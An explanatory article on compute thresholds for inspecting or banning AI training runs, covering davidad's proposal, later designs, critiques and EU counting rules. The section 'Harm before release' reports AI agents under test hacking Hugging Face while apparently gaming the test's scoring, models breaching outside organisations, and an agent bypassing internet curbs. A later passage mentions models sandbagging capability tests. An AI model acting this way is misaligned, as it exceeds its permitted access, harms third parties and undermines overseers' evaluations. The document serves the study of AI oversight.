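# Compute-graph size thresholds for inspecting and prohibiting AI runs

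## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A compute-graph size threshold is a legal limit on the amount of calculation that may go into an AI system before special rules apply. The total includes the proposed run, the earlier models it builds on, and the work of any model that wrote part of its training data. On 22 July 2023, David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who publishes as davidad, proposed two such limits in *Compute Thresholds*. Inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower limit while it happens. Runs above the higher limit would be prohibited unless a board of experts and the governments that are party to the rules granted an exception.

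In the year or so after the post, regulators began to use a simpler, related idea. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that authorities in the United States and the European Union used the number of operations in a model's training to identify general-purpose models that might pose large-scale risks. davidad's proposal also counts the computation that went into a model's ancestors, and it bans runs above its upper limit, whereas crossing a compute limit usually leads to extra scrutiny.

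### Training, compute and the graph

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large sets of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that turn an input into an output. Training determines the values of these numbers. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains the process with an image recogniser. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture, and a score reflects the probability given to the correct label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and repeats this a huge number of times.

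A training run is any computation that adjusts weights in this way. Fine-tuning is a training run that starts from an already trained model, often to make it better at a particular kind of task. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries things and good results raise its score. Inference is using a model to produce outputs without changing its weights.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that "compute" is used to mean both hardware and the amount of calculation. Size thresholds concern the amount, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre estimated in early 2025 that training models such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini series took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that would take around a billion years. FLOP/s measures speed,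 in operations per second. NVIDIA's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once.

The compute graph of a result is the network of computations that led to it, with a link wherever one computation used the output of another. Aguirre calls it the "compute causal graph" and includes a computation if changing its result could have changed the final output. He would let a developer leave out an earlier computation only with a clear reason to believe that it had no influence. The size of the graph is the total number of calculations in it.

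A small example, with invented figures, has five computations. The last of them, E, is the run for which a developer wants permission.

| Node | Computation | Uses the output of | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training a base model on human-written text | none | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| B | Training a second model on human-written text | none | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| C | Inference: the second model writes practice questions and answers | B | 2 × 10²³ |
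| D | Fine-tuning the base model on those questions and answers | A and C | 1 × 10²³ |
| E | Fine-tuning the result once more | D | 5 × 10²² |

Run E takes input directly only from D, but D used A and C, and C used B, so all four earlier computations are part of E's history. davidad calls A, B and C transitive inputs, meaning inputs to an input. The graph adds up to 9.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 187 times the size of run E alone.

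Suppose the law sets a limit at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Run E alone uses a hundredth of that, but all the runs in the graph add up to nearly twice the limit. The finished model has the same abilities whichever way a regulator counts, and most of them probably came from A. The basic case for counting ancestry is that a developer can do most of the training in one run and finish the model in another, and a rule about single runs would not count the first run's compute when applied to the second.

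### davidad's post of July 2023

The aim of *Compute Thresholds*, stated in its subtitle, is to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" accident during AI training runs. The analogy is to a germ escaping from the laboratory where it is studied. In this analogy, a model can be dangerous while it is still in training on the developer's own machines, before anyone decides to release it.

That is why davidad wants inspectors present during the run. For models below the lower threshold, he thinks it is safe to test the model after training, as long as its outputs have not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Above that threshold, he does not rely on testing afterwards, because an accident may already have happened by the end of training, and someone could still steal a model that fails the test or use it inside the company.

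The two thresholds divide all runs into three bands. davidad calls the lower one (the inspection threshold) the Frontier threshold and the higher one (the prohibition threshold) the Horizon threshold.

- Below the inspection threshold, a developer may train without supervision.
- Between the two, state or international inspectors test the model for dangerous capabilities at various points in training. They may pause the run if the model is becoming dangerous relative to the precautions in place, and the developer may appeal.
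- Above the prohibition threshold, the run may not go ahead without an exception.

To place a run in a band, the developer adds up all the computation in its causal history, back to before September 2021, in a unit that weights each calculation by its number format. Both thresholds rise slightly every day, and the expert board can vote to lower them quickly when someone finds a way to get more out of the same compute.

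In the post, davidad gives no number for either threshold. Inspection could begin at the scale of GPT-4, which Aguirre puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or far below or above it. The distance between the two thresholds is also unspecified, so the inspected band could be wide or almost empty. How strict the plan is depends on the prohibition threshold, which could be high enough to forbid no run that a company could afford or low enough to halt the field.

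The post, a numbered list of rules, also gives reasons for only a few of them. One is the daily increase, which davidad wants in order to avoid the jump in capabilities that might follow if a pause simply ended on a given date.

Some of the ideas were already in circulation. AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023) collects several papers from the preceding months, including two that bear directly on the plan. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind had argued that developers need "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model could, for example, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people. In March Shavit had described how governments might check compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the specialised chips. davidad named the evaluations as part of an inspector's job but put off the monitoring.

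He put off a good deal else. Four things, he wrote, were outside the proposal and left for future work:

- licensing of developers, users and inspectors;
- registration of plans for training and deployment;
- tracking of the high-throughput chips that large runs need, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H800;
- verification that a graph is as small as its developer claims, especially when the claim falls just under the inspection threshold.

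These are large gaps, since the rules depend on most of what is missing. Inspectors cannot attend a run they have not heard about, so some form of registration is almost essential. A developer whose true total is slightly above the inspection threshold has a motive to report one slightly below it, and without verification nobody would catch the false report. In 2023 davidad proposed what to measure and what should follow from the measurement, but he left open how a government would find the runs and check the figures.

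He also limited the plan's purpose. Models below the inspection threshold may still help people do harm, and he added a line saying the proposal does not dismiss those misuse risks. Other rules are needed to address them, and small models would need testing before release in any case.

### Later designs

Discussions of such a regime often refer to three later plans. Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute but writes here in his own name, published *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that can do more than large groups of top human experts working together, and he combines compute caps with strict liability and tiered safety regulation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation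 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The third plan, *A Narrow Path*, is older than Aguirre's essay. Aguirre endorses it and describes it as more centralised than his own plan, with all frontier development going through a single international body and categorical prohibitions in place of graduated restrictions.

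Like davidad, Aguirre measures a whole causal history, but he stops tracing at a different point, where a human has made a significant change to the input. Unlike davidad, he also caps how fast a model runs. Scher and colleagues keep davidad's three bands but apply their limits to the training run, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP and prohibition from 10²⁴.

Run E in the example uses 5 × 10²² FLOP by itself, so it falls in the agreement's monitored band and could go ahead with approval. If its history is counted too, the total is more than nine times the agreement's ban threshold. The low threshold makes up for part of the difference, because a developer could not legally start run A or run B under the agreement. It does less about models that already exist, because the agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI. A rule about single runs therefore restricts new base models more than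 what developers build from old ones.

### Reception, and davidad's later views

The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* listing shows the post with a score of 26 and two comments. One commenter asked what it meant to "recursively aggregate transitive inputs". The other comment answered with an example of three runs in which each later run fine-tunes the previous run's model, and the compute of all three counts against the limit for the last.

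The proposal did reach one policy document, a set of recommendations for the Foundation Models Taskforce, which the British government had just set up with £100 million. The document links to *Compute Thresholds* and is dated 21 July 2023, almost the same time that *Compute Thresholds* appeared. It includes both thresholds under davidad's names, with mandatory oversight above the first and a default prohibition above the second. But it describes the quantity to measure as the total computation used for a model's training run, leaving out the model's ancestry, and refers readers to davidad for the details.

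davidad himself came back to the thresholds a month later. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023) gives thirteen problems and his answer to each. Most of the answers belong to a research plan called Safeguarded AI, in which a very capable system works inside a sealed computing environment and people take out only those plans that come with a proof of safety. Such a scheme is no help if somebody else builds an unsafe superintelligence first, or steals one. His reply to that problem is "effectively-global Compute Thresholds" and the infrastructure to monitor them. The purpose has widened here from preventing accidents to holding back rivals. He thought it feasible because dangerous capabilities seemed, "for now", to depend on large amounts of hardware, which governments could control as they control other dangerous substances.

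davidad's profile lists him as programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, where he launched a programme under the name of that plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he has since handed the post to Nora Ammann. His view of the politics has changed as well. In 2026 he gave a long interview to a podcast, and the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* report that he now regards agreements to slow the AI frontier as dead. The reason they give is China's effort to break its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines for etching the most advanced chips. He has also become much less worried, and puts the chance of catastrophe below five per cent.

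The notes paraphrase davidad and do not mention the 2023 thresholds. Still, a default ban on the largest runs is clearly an agreement to slow frontier development, and if China had its own supply of advanced chips, that would weaken the hardware control he had relied on. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they conclude that governments should have a detailed plan ready for when it does. According to the podcast, davidad has turned instead to agreements against misuse, under which companies would keep their most capable models behind filters and not publish the weights.

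## Choosing size as the trigger

davidad gave no argument for size as the thing to measure, but one is easy to put together. If an accident can happen before release, as he feared, a check at release comes too late. Nobody can reliably predict before a run what the finished model will be able to do. The developer can, however, estimate how much computation the run will take, and a regulator can act on that estimate before training starts. So the law should use size to decide which runs inspectors attend.

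The argument also depends on larger runs being more dangerous, a premise that people often leave unstated. Most of the dispute over compute thresholds is about that premise.

### Harm before release

Harm from AI models before their release was only a hypothesis in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 there were real cases. Between 11 and 13 July, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). It had been testing their hacking ability. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated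 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

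So a system can reach other people's computers before any release check. The incidents only partly fit davidad's plan, because just one, the September case, happened during a training run. An inspector who left when training ended would have missed the others, so oversight would have to cover internal testing too. All the systems came from two of the largest developers. This could be because danger grows with size, or because the largest developers run most of the risky tests and publish what goes wrong. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the size at which oversight should begin, though they are good evidence that it should begin before release.

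### What a developer can know before a run

Developers can predict a planned model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fairly well because loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Researchers call the formulas that describe this relationship scaling laws.

Abilities are harder to predict. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend size as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some cases the trend recovered with further scaling. On other tasks, ability seemed to jump. Part of the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task in about 1 per cent of attempts. The completion rate rises to 12 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy per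 step, 36 per cent at 95, and 82 per cent at 99. Scoring only the finished task can therefore make gradual improvement at each step look like a sudden new ability.

Researchers have also tried to forecast dangerous capabilities directly. Heim and Koessler think these forecasts are probably still very unreliable, because the forecasters disagreed so much.

If nobody can tell what a planned run will produce, there is good reason to distrust a developer's assurance that its next model will be harmless, but nobody can predict the result from the run's size either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* partly concedes this when it describes performance as following compute "with occasional surprising leaps". A size threshold can still trigger inspections without an accurate forecast. It has to separate the runs that might produce something dangerous from the much larger number that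 almost certainly will not. A run bigger than any before it belongs in the first group, since nobody has yet seen what a model of that size can do.

Size is much easier to estimate. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A planned model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can check this figure against its hardware, since 5,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 70 days for the run. Developers have to do this arithmetic anyway. Heim and Koessler point out that a leading-edge run often needs tens of thousands of chips, so developers have a strong commercial reason to get the estimate right.

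The estimate is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because a developer may keep a run going for as long as the model improves. A regulator could ask for a maximum and require the developer to stop there or apply again.

### How closely size tracks danger

Heim and Koessler describe the link between compute and risk as a chain. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of the correlations is perfect, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected the two ends, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. (The 0.8 is an invented figure; nobody has measured the last link.)

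They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still prefer it because a regulator can use it early and cheaply. In their rough ranking of possible measures, training compute scores medium for correlation with risk but high for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and checking by outsiders. Tests of a model's capabilities score medium to high for correlation with risk but lower on the other three. Larger runs also cost more. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments. A high limit would therefore mostly affect companies that could afford to comply.

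They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. Runs above the limit would face reporting duties and closer examination, and the findings would determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes using compute to select models for capability tests, reporting and monitoring of incidents, and accepts that the measure is imprecise.

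The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. In the passages that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she describes the relationship between compute and risk as highly uncertain and fast-changing, and fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from her lab, argues that capability depends on much besides compute, including data quality, network design and work done after the main training, and that risk depends on much besides capability. For example, a language model that searches a historical archive is less worrying than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes.

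The paper cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats in images, and a paper from a year later that did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the number of processors used. Graphics chips perform far more operations per second than ordinary cores, so the number of operations may have fallen by much less.

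Cohere also reports that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison also leaves out the number of operations. According to their developers, Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb, that is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for the Llama model. The Llama model had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. It still performed better with less compute, and it did so within a year or so of Falcon's release.

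A standard reply to examples like this is that small models catch up with *older* large ones, while new abilities first appear in the largest models of the day. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which answered critics when California Governor Gavin Newsom was questioning such thresholds, relies on this reply. It argues that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so a regulator who wants to catch a danger when it first appears should focus on those models.

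GPT-5 weakened that reply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI shifting its effort towards post-training, the further training after a model's first large run. Both models came from the same company, so this was no longer a comparison between a small model and an outdated rival. A compute limit set between the two runs would have triggered an inspection of GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, although a limit below both would have caught both.

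davidad's way of counting answers part of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways to gain capability with little or no extra training compute:

- letting a finished model calculate for longer on each question;
- distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one;
- fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training.

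A count of the whole compute graph includes the large model behind a distilled model and the base model behind a fine-tuned one, so distilled and fine-tuned models don't look small. The count doesn't capture gains from longer computation when a model is used, or from better data and methods. GPT-5's total would depend on which earlier models helped produce its training data, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to work that out.

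Heim and Koessler give compute high scores for measurement and checking, but those scores apply to the compute of one large training run, which is all they recommend counting. A graph that includes a model's ancestry is a better guide to where the model's abilities came from, but the total is harder to calculate and harder for an outsider to confirm.

### Objections from critics and industry

Cohere warns that developers would game the limit by keeping compute just below it and improving the model in other ways. Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability and therefore risk. Better methods do let a developer achieve the same capability with less compute, but they regard that as ordinary progress, not evasion. The reply is right for a fixed method, but it does not cover the developer's choice of method. A strict limit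 would give every company near it a reason to look for methods that save compute, so the progress would be partly a response to the law.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a size limit may miss smaller models with harmful abilities while overwhelming evaluators with large, harmless ones. A regulator can clear a large, harmless model after testing it, and EU law already lets a provider show that a model above its limit poses no systemic risk. Catching small, dangerous models requires a lower limit or a separate rule, such as the tests before release that davidad wanted.

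Hooker also objected that the limits of the time rested on belief about the future. Cohere's (2024) summary of her essay notes that no deployed model then met the criteria of the US executive order on AI, so the order emphasized unforeseen risks from future systems rather than harms from existing ones. That was a fair description of the order, but a rule about accidents during training is meant to address future systems, because once a model is in use it is too late to inspect its training. Transformer calls the risks from future systems "anticipated" and agrees that size is a poor guide to other risks, such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent. The 2026 incidents have also made the belief about future risks less speculative than it was when Hooker wrote.

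Cohere's more practical worry is that safety teams have limited time, and if they spend it on paperwork for hypothetical dangers, they may have less for bias and misinformation. The size of this problem depends on how many runs exceed the limit.

The two sides also make different comparisons with other fields. Cohere points to thresholds for low birth weight and for collisions between aircraft and obstacles, where good evidence links the measurement directly to the harm. Heim and Koessler point to American pollution rules, under which a contaminant above a certain concentration triggers a fuller assessment. Compute is more like the pollution case, because nobody can state the chance of disaster at 10²⁶ FLOP the way a doctor can state the risks at a given birth weight.

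The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. The Frontier Model Forum thinks compute is at best an initial filter, which is how Heim and Koessler propose using it. Even Cohere does not ask governments to drop it, and recommends clearer rules for counting compute, limits that are updated as the field changes, and additional measures of risk.

### Expert opinion in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts between mid-September and mid-October 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts or from leading research institutions. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

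Respondents were most divided over the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. It averaged 0.28, close to neutral, while thresholds based on capability averaged 1.13. Respondents were more favourable to the limited use of compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, which averaged 0.68. They agreed much more strongly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

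Views differed partly by employment sector. Private-sector respondents gave using compute to select systems for scrutiny an average score of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Company staff may know better than outsiders how loose the link is, and they would also bear the cost of the rule. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and only about a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector.

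Two results are relevant to davidad's design. Respondents disagreed with having a single compute threshold (−0.53) but were nearly neutral on having at least two (0.24), and about one in seven said they did not know. Respondents also supported checking for crossed thresholds before deployment (1.46) more than during training (0.83). The survey took place almost two years before the Hugging Face attack, so a new one might find more support for checks during training.

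Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 respondents. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 wanted it combined with other thresholds, and three thought it was enough by itself. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so respondents may appear more supportive of them than they are.

### Other possible triggers

An alternative is to measure capability directly. The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common type in its industry's safety frameworks. But testers need a model to test, so a capability trigger cannot be used to decide whether inspectors should be present when training begins. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a developer or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the test results.

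Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' published capability thresholds differ so much that third parties have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. A common standard would help, but someone would still have to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that testing every new model would crush start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that predictably pose no danger.

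Another option, "effective compute", is meant to combine size and capability. It adjusts a run's compute for improvements in method, so that a more efficient run counts as larger. Heim and Koessler find it promising but advise regulators against using it for now. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and the calculation needs results from a finished model.

Developer spending is known in advance, since a company sets a budget before it trains, but it is less informative about the model. Two developers may pay very different prices for the same calculations, and a government may give chips to its own laboratory for free. Prices also change over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a fixed spending limit would allow runs four times as large after a little over four years.

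The number of users is a sensible trigger for catching widespread faults in a product. The EU uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks to society. But a model still in training has no users, so this trigger misses the accidents davidad had in mind, as well as theft and use inside the company.

| Trigger | When a regulator can have the figure | Who can check it | What it misses |
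|---|---|---|---|
| Size | An estimate before training, a count afterwards | Cloud companies and others who can see chip use; ancestry needs records as well | Small dangerous models; gains from better methods or from longer calculation in use |
| Capability | During and after training | Skilled testers with access to the model | Harm before the first test; abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Spending | A budget before training, accounts afterwards | Auditors with access to the company's books | Cheap dangerous models; developers with free or subsidised chips |
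| Users | After release | The company, and regulators who can see its records | Accidents in training, theft and internal use |

A law can combine these criteria. An article in Transformer mentions versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill, that would have required tests for models above a compute or cost limit, or with abilities similar to those of models above the compute limit. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars to prepare, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to make sure they can change both the metric and the threshold value. davidad's plan also combines criteria, since a run's size triggers an inspection and the inspectors' findings determine whether it continues.

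### From scrutiny to prohibition

Nearly all of this supports using size as a reason to look more closely at a run. davidad also uses it to forbid runs, which is further than most defenders of compute thresholds go. Transformer says it would be foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model. Heim and Koessler think a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, with better measures used for burdensome, final ones. They accept that a higher limit can carry a stricter duty, and they have fewer reservations when the limit is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. That is the closest they come to supporting something like a prohibition threshold, but they had in mind a rule requiring large cloud companies to know their customers.

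Wrongly flagging a safe run does more harm under a ban than under an inspection rule. Suppose 100 planned runs cross a limit and five of them would turn out to be dangerous. If crossing the limit triggers an inspection, 95 developers are inspected unnecessarily. Under a ban, those developers lose their runs, and the public loses whatever good the models would have done. A proxy that is good enough for the inspection rule may therefore be far too crude for the ban, even with davidad's procedure for exceptions.

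The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that governments should set the limits conservatively because nobody knows how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and the institute's example agreement would use size to ban runs as well as to monitor them. This makes sense if a single missed run could be catastrophic and inspectors could not be trusted to stop it in time. The case for a ban therefore depends on how likely inspectors are to fail, which can't be inferred from the correlation between compute and capability.

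## Tracing which computations count

Before a regulator can compare a run with a limit, someone has to decide which earlier computations count as part of the run. That was simple for run E, because the table listed every computation and link. But real developers download models whose history they don't know and train on text from millions of unnamed sources. A rule for tracing earlier computations has to specify where developers must look and when they may stop.

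### davidad's causal-history rule

In *Compute Thresholds*, davidad asks for "all computations in the causal history of the proposed execution", so the developer has to trace inputs back to September 2021 or to material that no computer produced.

He mentions two kinds of ancestor in particular. One is the base model in fine-tuning, which is easy to identify because the developer has to load its weights. The other is any model that "may have been used" to generate some of the training data. A developer who buys a set of mathematics problems may not know whether a person or a model wrote them. This wording suggests that a possible source counts unless the developer can rule it out. If only known sources counted, a developer could lower its total by not asking the supplier.

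The rule covers inference as well as training, and inference can account for most of the computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title). DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each good move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the operations that adjust weights would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

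davidad does not explain the choice of September 2021. Most of GPT-4's training data ended then, and ChatGPT appeared more than a year later, so the date falls before large amounts of chatbot text reached the web. Some machine-written text is older, but the models behind it were small by later standards. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the usual rule of thumb. If a limit stood at 6 × 10²⁵, leaving out GPT-3 would cause an error of half a per cent.

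### The safe harbour

A developer can avoid the tracing if the run meets a condition that davidad calls a safe harbour. Every number in the run's compute graph must originate in either a random draw from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or pieces of data that the developer has joined together in random order. The developer must be able to prove that each piece existed before September 2021. The run's own compute still counts, but the developer need not account for anything earlier.

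davidad gives no reasons for these requirements, though each appears to close a particular gap.

Developers normally start a new network with small random numbers, which rule out a hidden base model because they contain nothing from earlier training. Naming the distribution also makes it harder for a developer to present a trained model's weights as random. This is only a partial defence, because trained weights can look roughly bell-shaped too. An inspector would therefore want to know how the developer produced the numbers.

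The age requirement keeps out the work of recent models. A web page saved in 2020 cannot contain an answer by GPT-4. (Proving the age of data is a problem of verification.)

The random order prevents developers from hiding newer information in the arrangement of old data. All data consists of bytes, and all 256 possible bytes existed long before 2021. If developers could arrange very short pieces as they liked, they could spell out the weights of last year's model and truthfully claim that every piece was old. Longer pieces can carry information in the same way. The order of a billion documents can encode about 3.6 gigabytes, enough to hold the weights of a model with nearly two billion parameters. Random ordering also prevents developers from using a recent model to sort the documents into the most effective order for training.

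Few commercial developers could use the safe harbour. Their model would have no information about the world after the summer of 2021, and they could not fine-tune it on new examples, even ones written by people. The safe harbour would probably suit research groups and projects that work with old archives. Developers who don't qualify have to trace their inputs instead. Text that a person wrote without a model's help adds nothing to the total, but the developer has to establish that a person wrote it.

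### Aguirre's cut-off at human changes

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines a network's "Training Compute" as the total in its compute causal graph, including data preparation and fine-tuning. For a distilled model, this includes the training of the larger teacher model. He also defines "Output Compute", which adds the calculations for producing a particular answer, and uses it for his limit on how fast a model may run.

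He traces inputs recursively, as davidad does, but stops wherever a human has made a significant change. Some such limit is hard to avoid. If a journalist asks a chatbot for background and then writes an article in her own words, a different answer from the chatbot could have led to a different article. Without a limit, anyone who trains on the article would therefore have to count the chatbot's computation.

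Aguirre does not define "significant", so a developer could hire people to make a small edit to each machine-written sample and claim that the changes qualify. Substantially editing every sample would be very expensive at scale. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher model with 200 billion parameters can write 2.5 trillion tokens with 10²⁴ FLOP. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take more than 60,000 working years. A regulator could therefore assume that nobody has significantly changed a dataset of this size, whatever the developer claims, but would find smaller datasets harder to judge.

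Aguirre's rule also depends on human judgement when a developer trains several models and discards some. If a person chooses which to discard, the compute used to train those models doesn't count towards the one the developer keeps. Suppose a company trains 20 variants with 10²⁴ FLOP each and an employee picks the best. The company reports 10²⁴ FLOP, though it used 2 × 10²⁵. This keeps ordinary experiments out of the total, but choosing the best of 20 is also a way to use compute to get a more capable model. If an automatic test made the choice, all 20 would count, because a different result in any trial could have changed which one was chosen. It is unclear whether the other 19 count if a manager just approves the test's top scorer.

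### The European Commission's list

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what "cumulative" covers. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

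As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives examples on each side.

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Calculations that directly update the weights | Tests that do nothing to improve the model |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
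| The training behind any weights they merge or start from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers |
| | Experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them |

The treatment of discarded material differs from Aguirre's. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. Failed experiments in generating data do not count.

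The larger difference from davidad concerns teacher models. The Commission counts the compute a teacher uses to generate private data but exempts the compute used to train the teacher. It gives no reason for the exemption, though one may be that a developer often cannot find out how much compute another company's model took. A small student of a very large teacher can therefore have a small declared total. Counting ancestry should have prevented developers from using distillation, among other methods, to get around a compute limit, but in the EU distillation still largely works. The Commission can still designate such a model as risky on other grounds.

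Separately from the count, the guidelines use a one-third rule to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The company making the change becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk. The European Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's behaviour significantly, but acknowledges that few modifications may currently be that large.

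The Commission does not explain how the rule applies to a series of modifications by different companies. If each company compares its own work with the model it received, five in a row could each add 30 per cent. The last model would have about 3.7 times the compute of the original, and none of the five would have become a provider. davidad's rule avoids this because the last company has to count all the earlier compute.

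### One model under four rules

The rules give very different totals for the same model. In this invented example, a developer trains a base model, X, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make Y. Separately, the developer trains X further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make a teacher model, T. It uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training data with T and keeps that data private. Finally, it fine-tunes Y on the data with 10²⁴ FLOP to make Z.

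| Rule | What counts towards Z | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| davidad, each computation once | Everything | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| davidad, each path separately | Everything, with X counted twice | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | Everything | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre, if people have significantly changed the practice data | X and the fine-tuning of Y and Z | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission | X, the fine-tuning of Y and Z, and the writing of the data | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
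| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | The last fine-tuning run | 10²⁴ |

The European Commission's figure depends on T's work counting as distillation, a term the guidelines do not define. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, so X, Y, T and Z may legally be one model. That should not put T's training back in the total, because the exemption applies even when the parent and the student are the same model.

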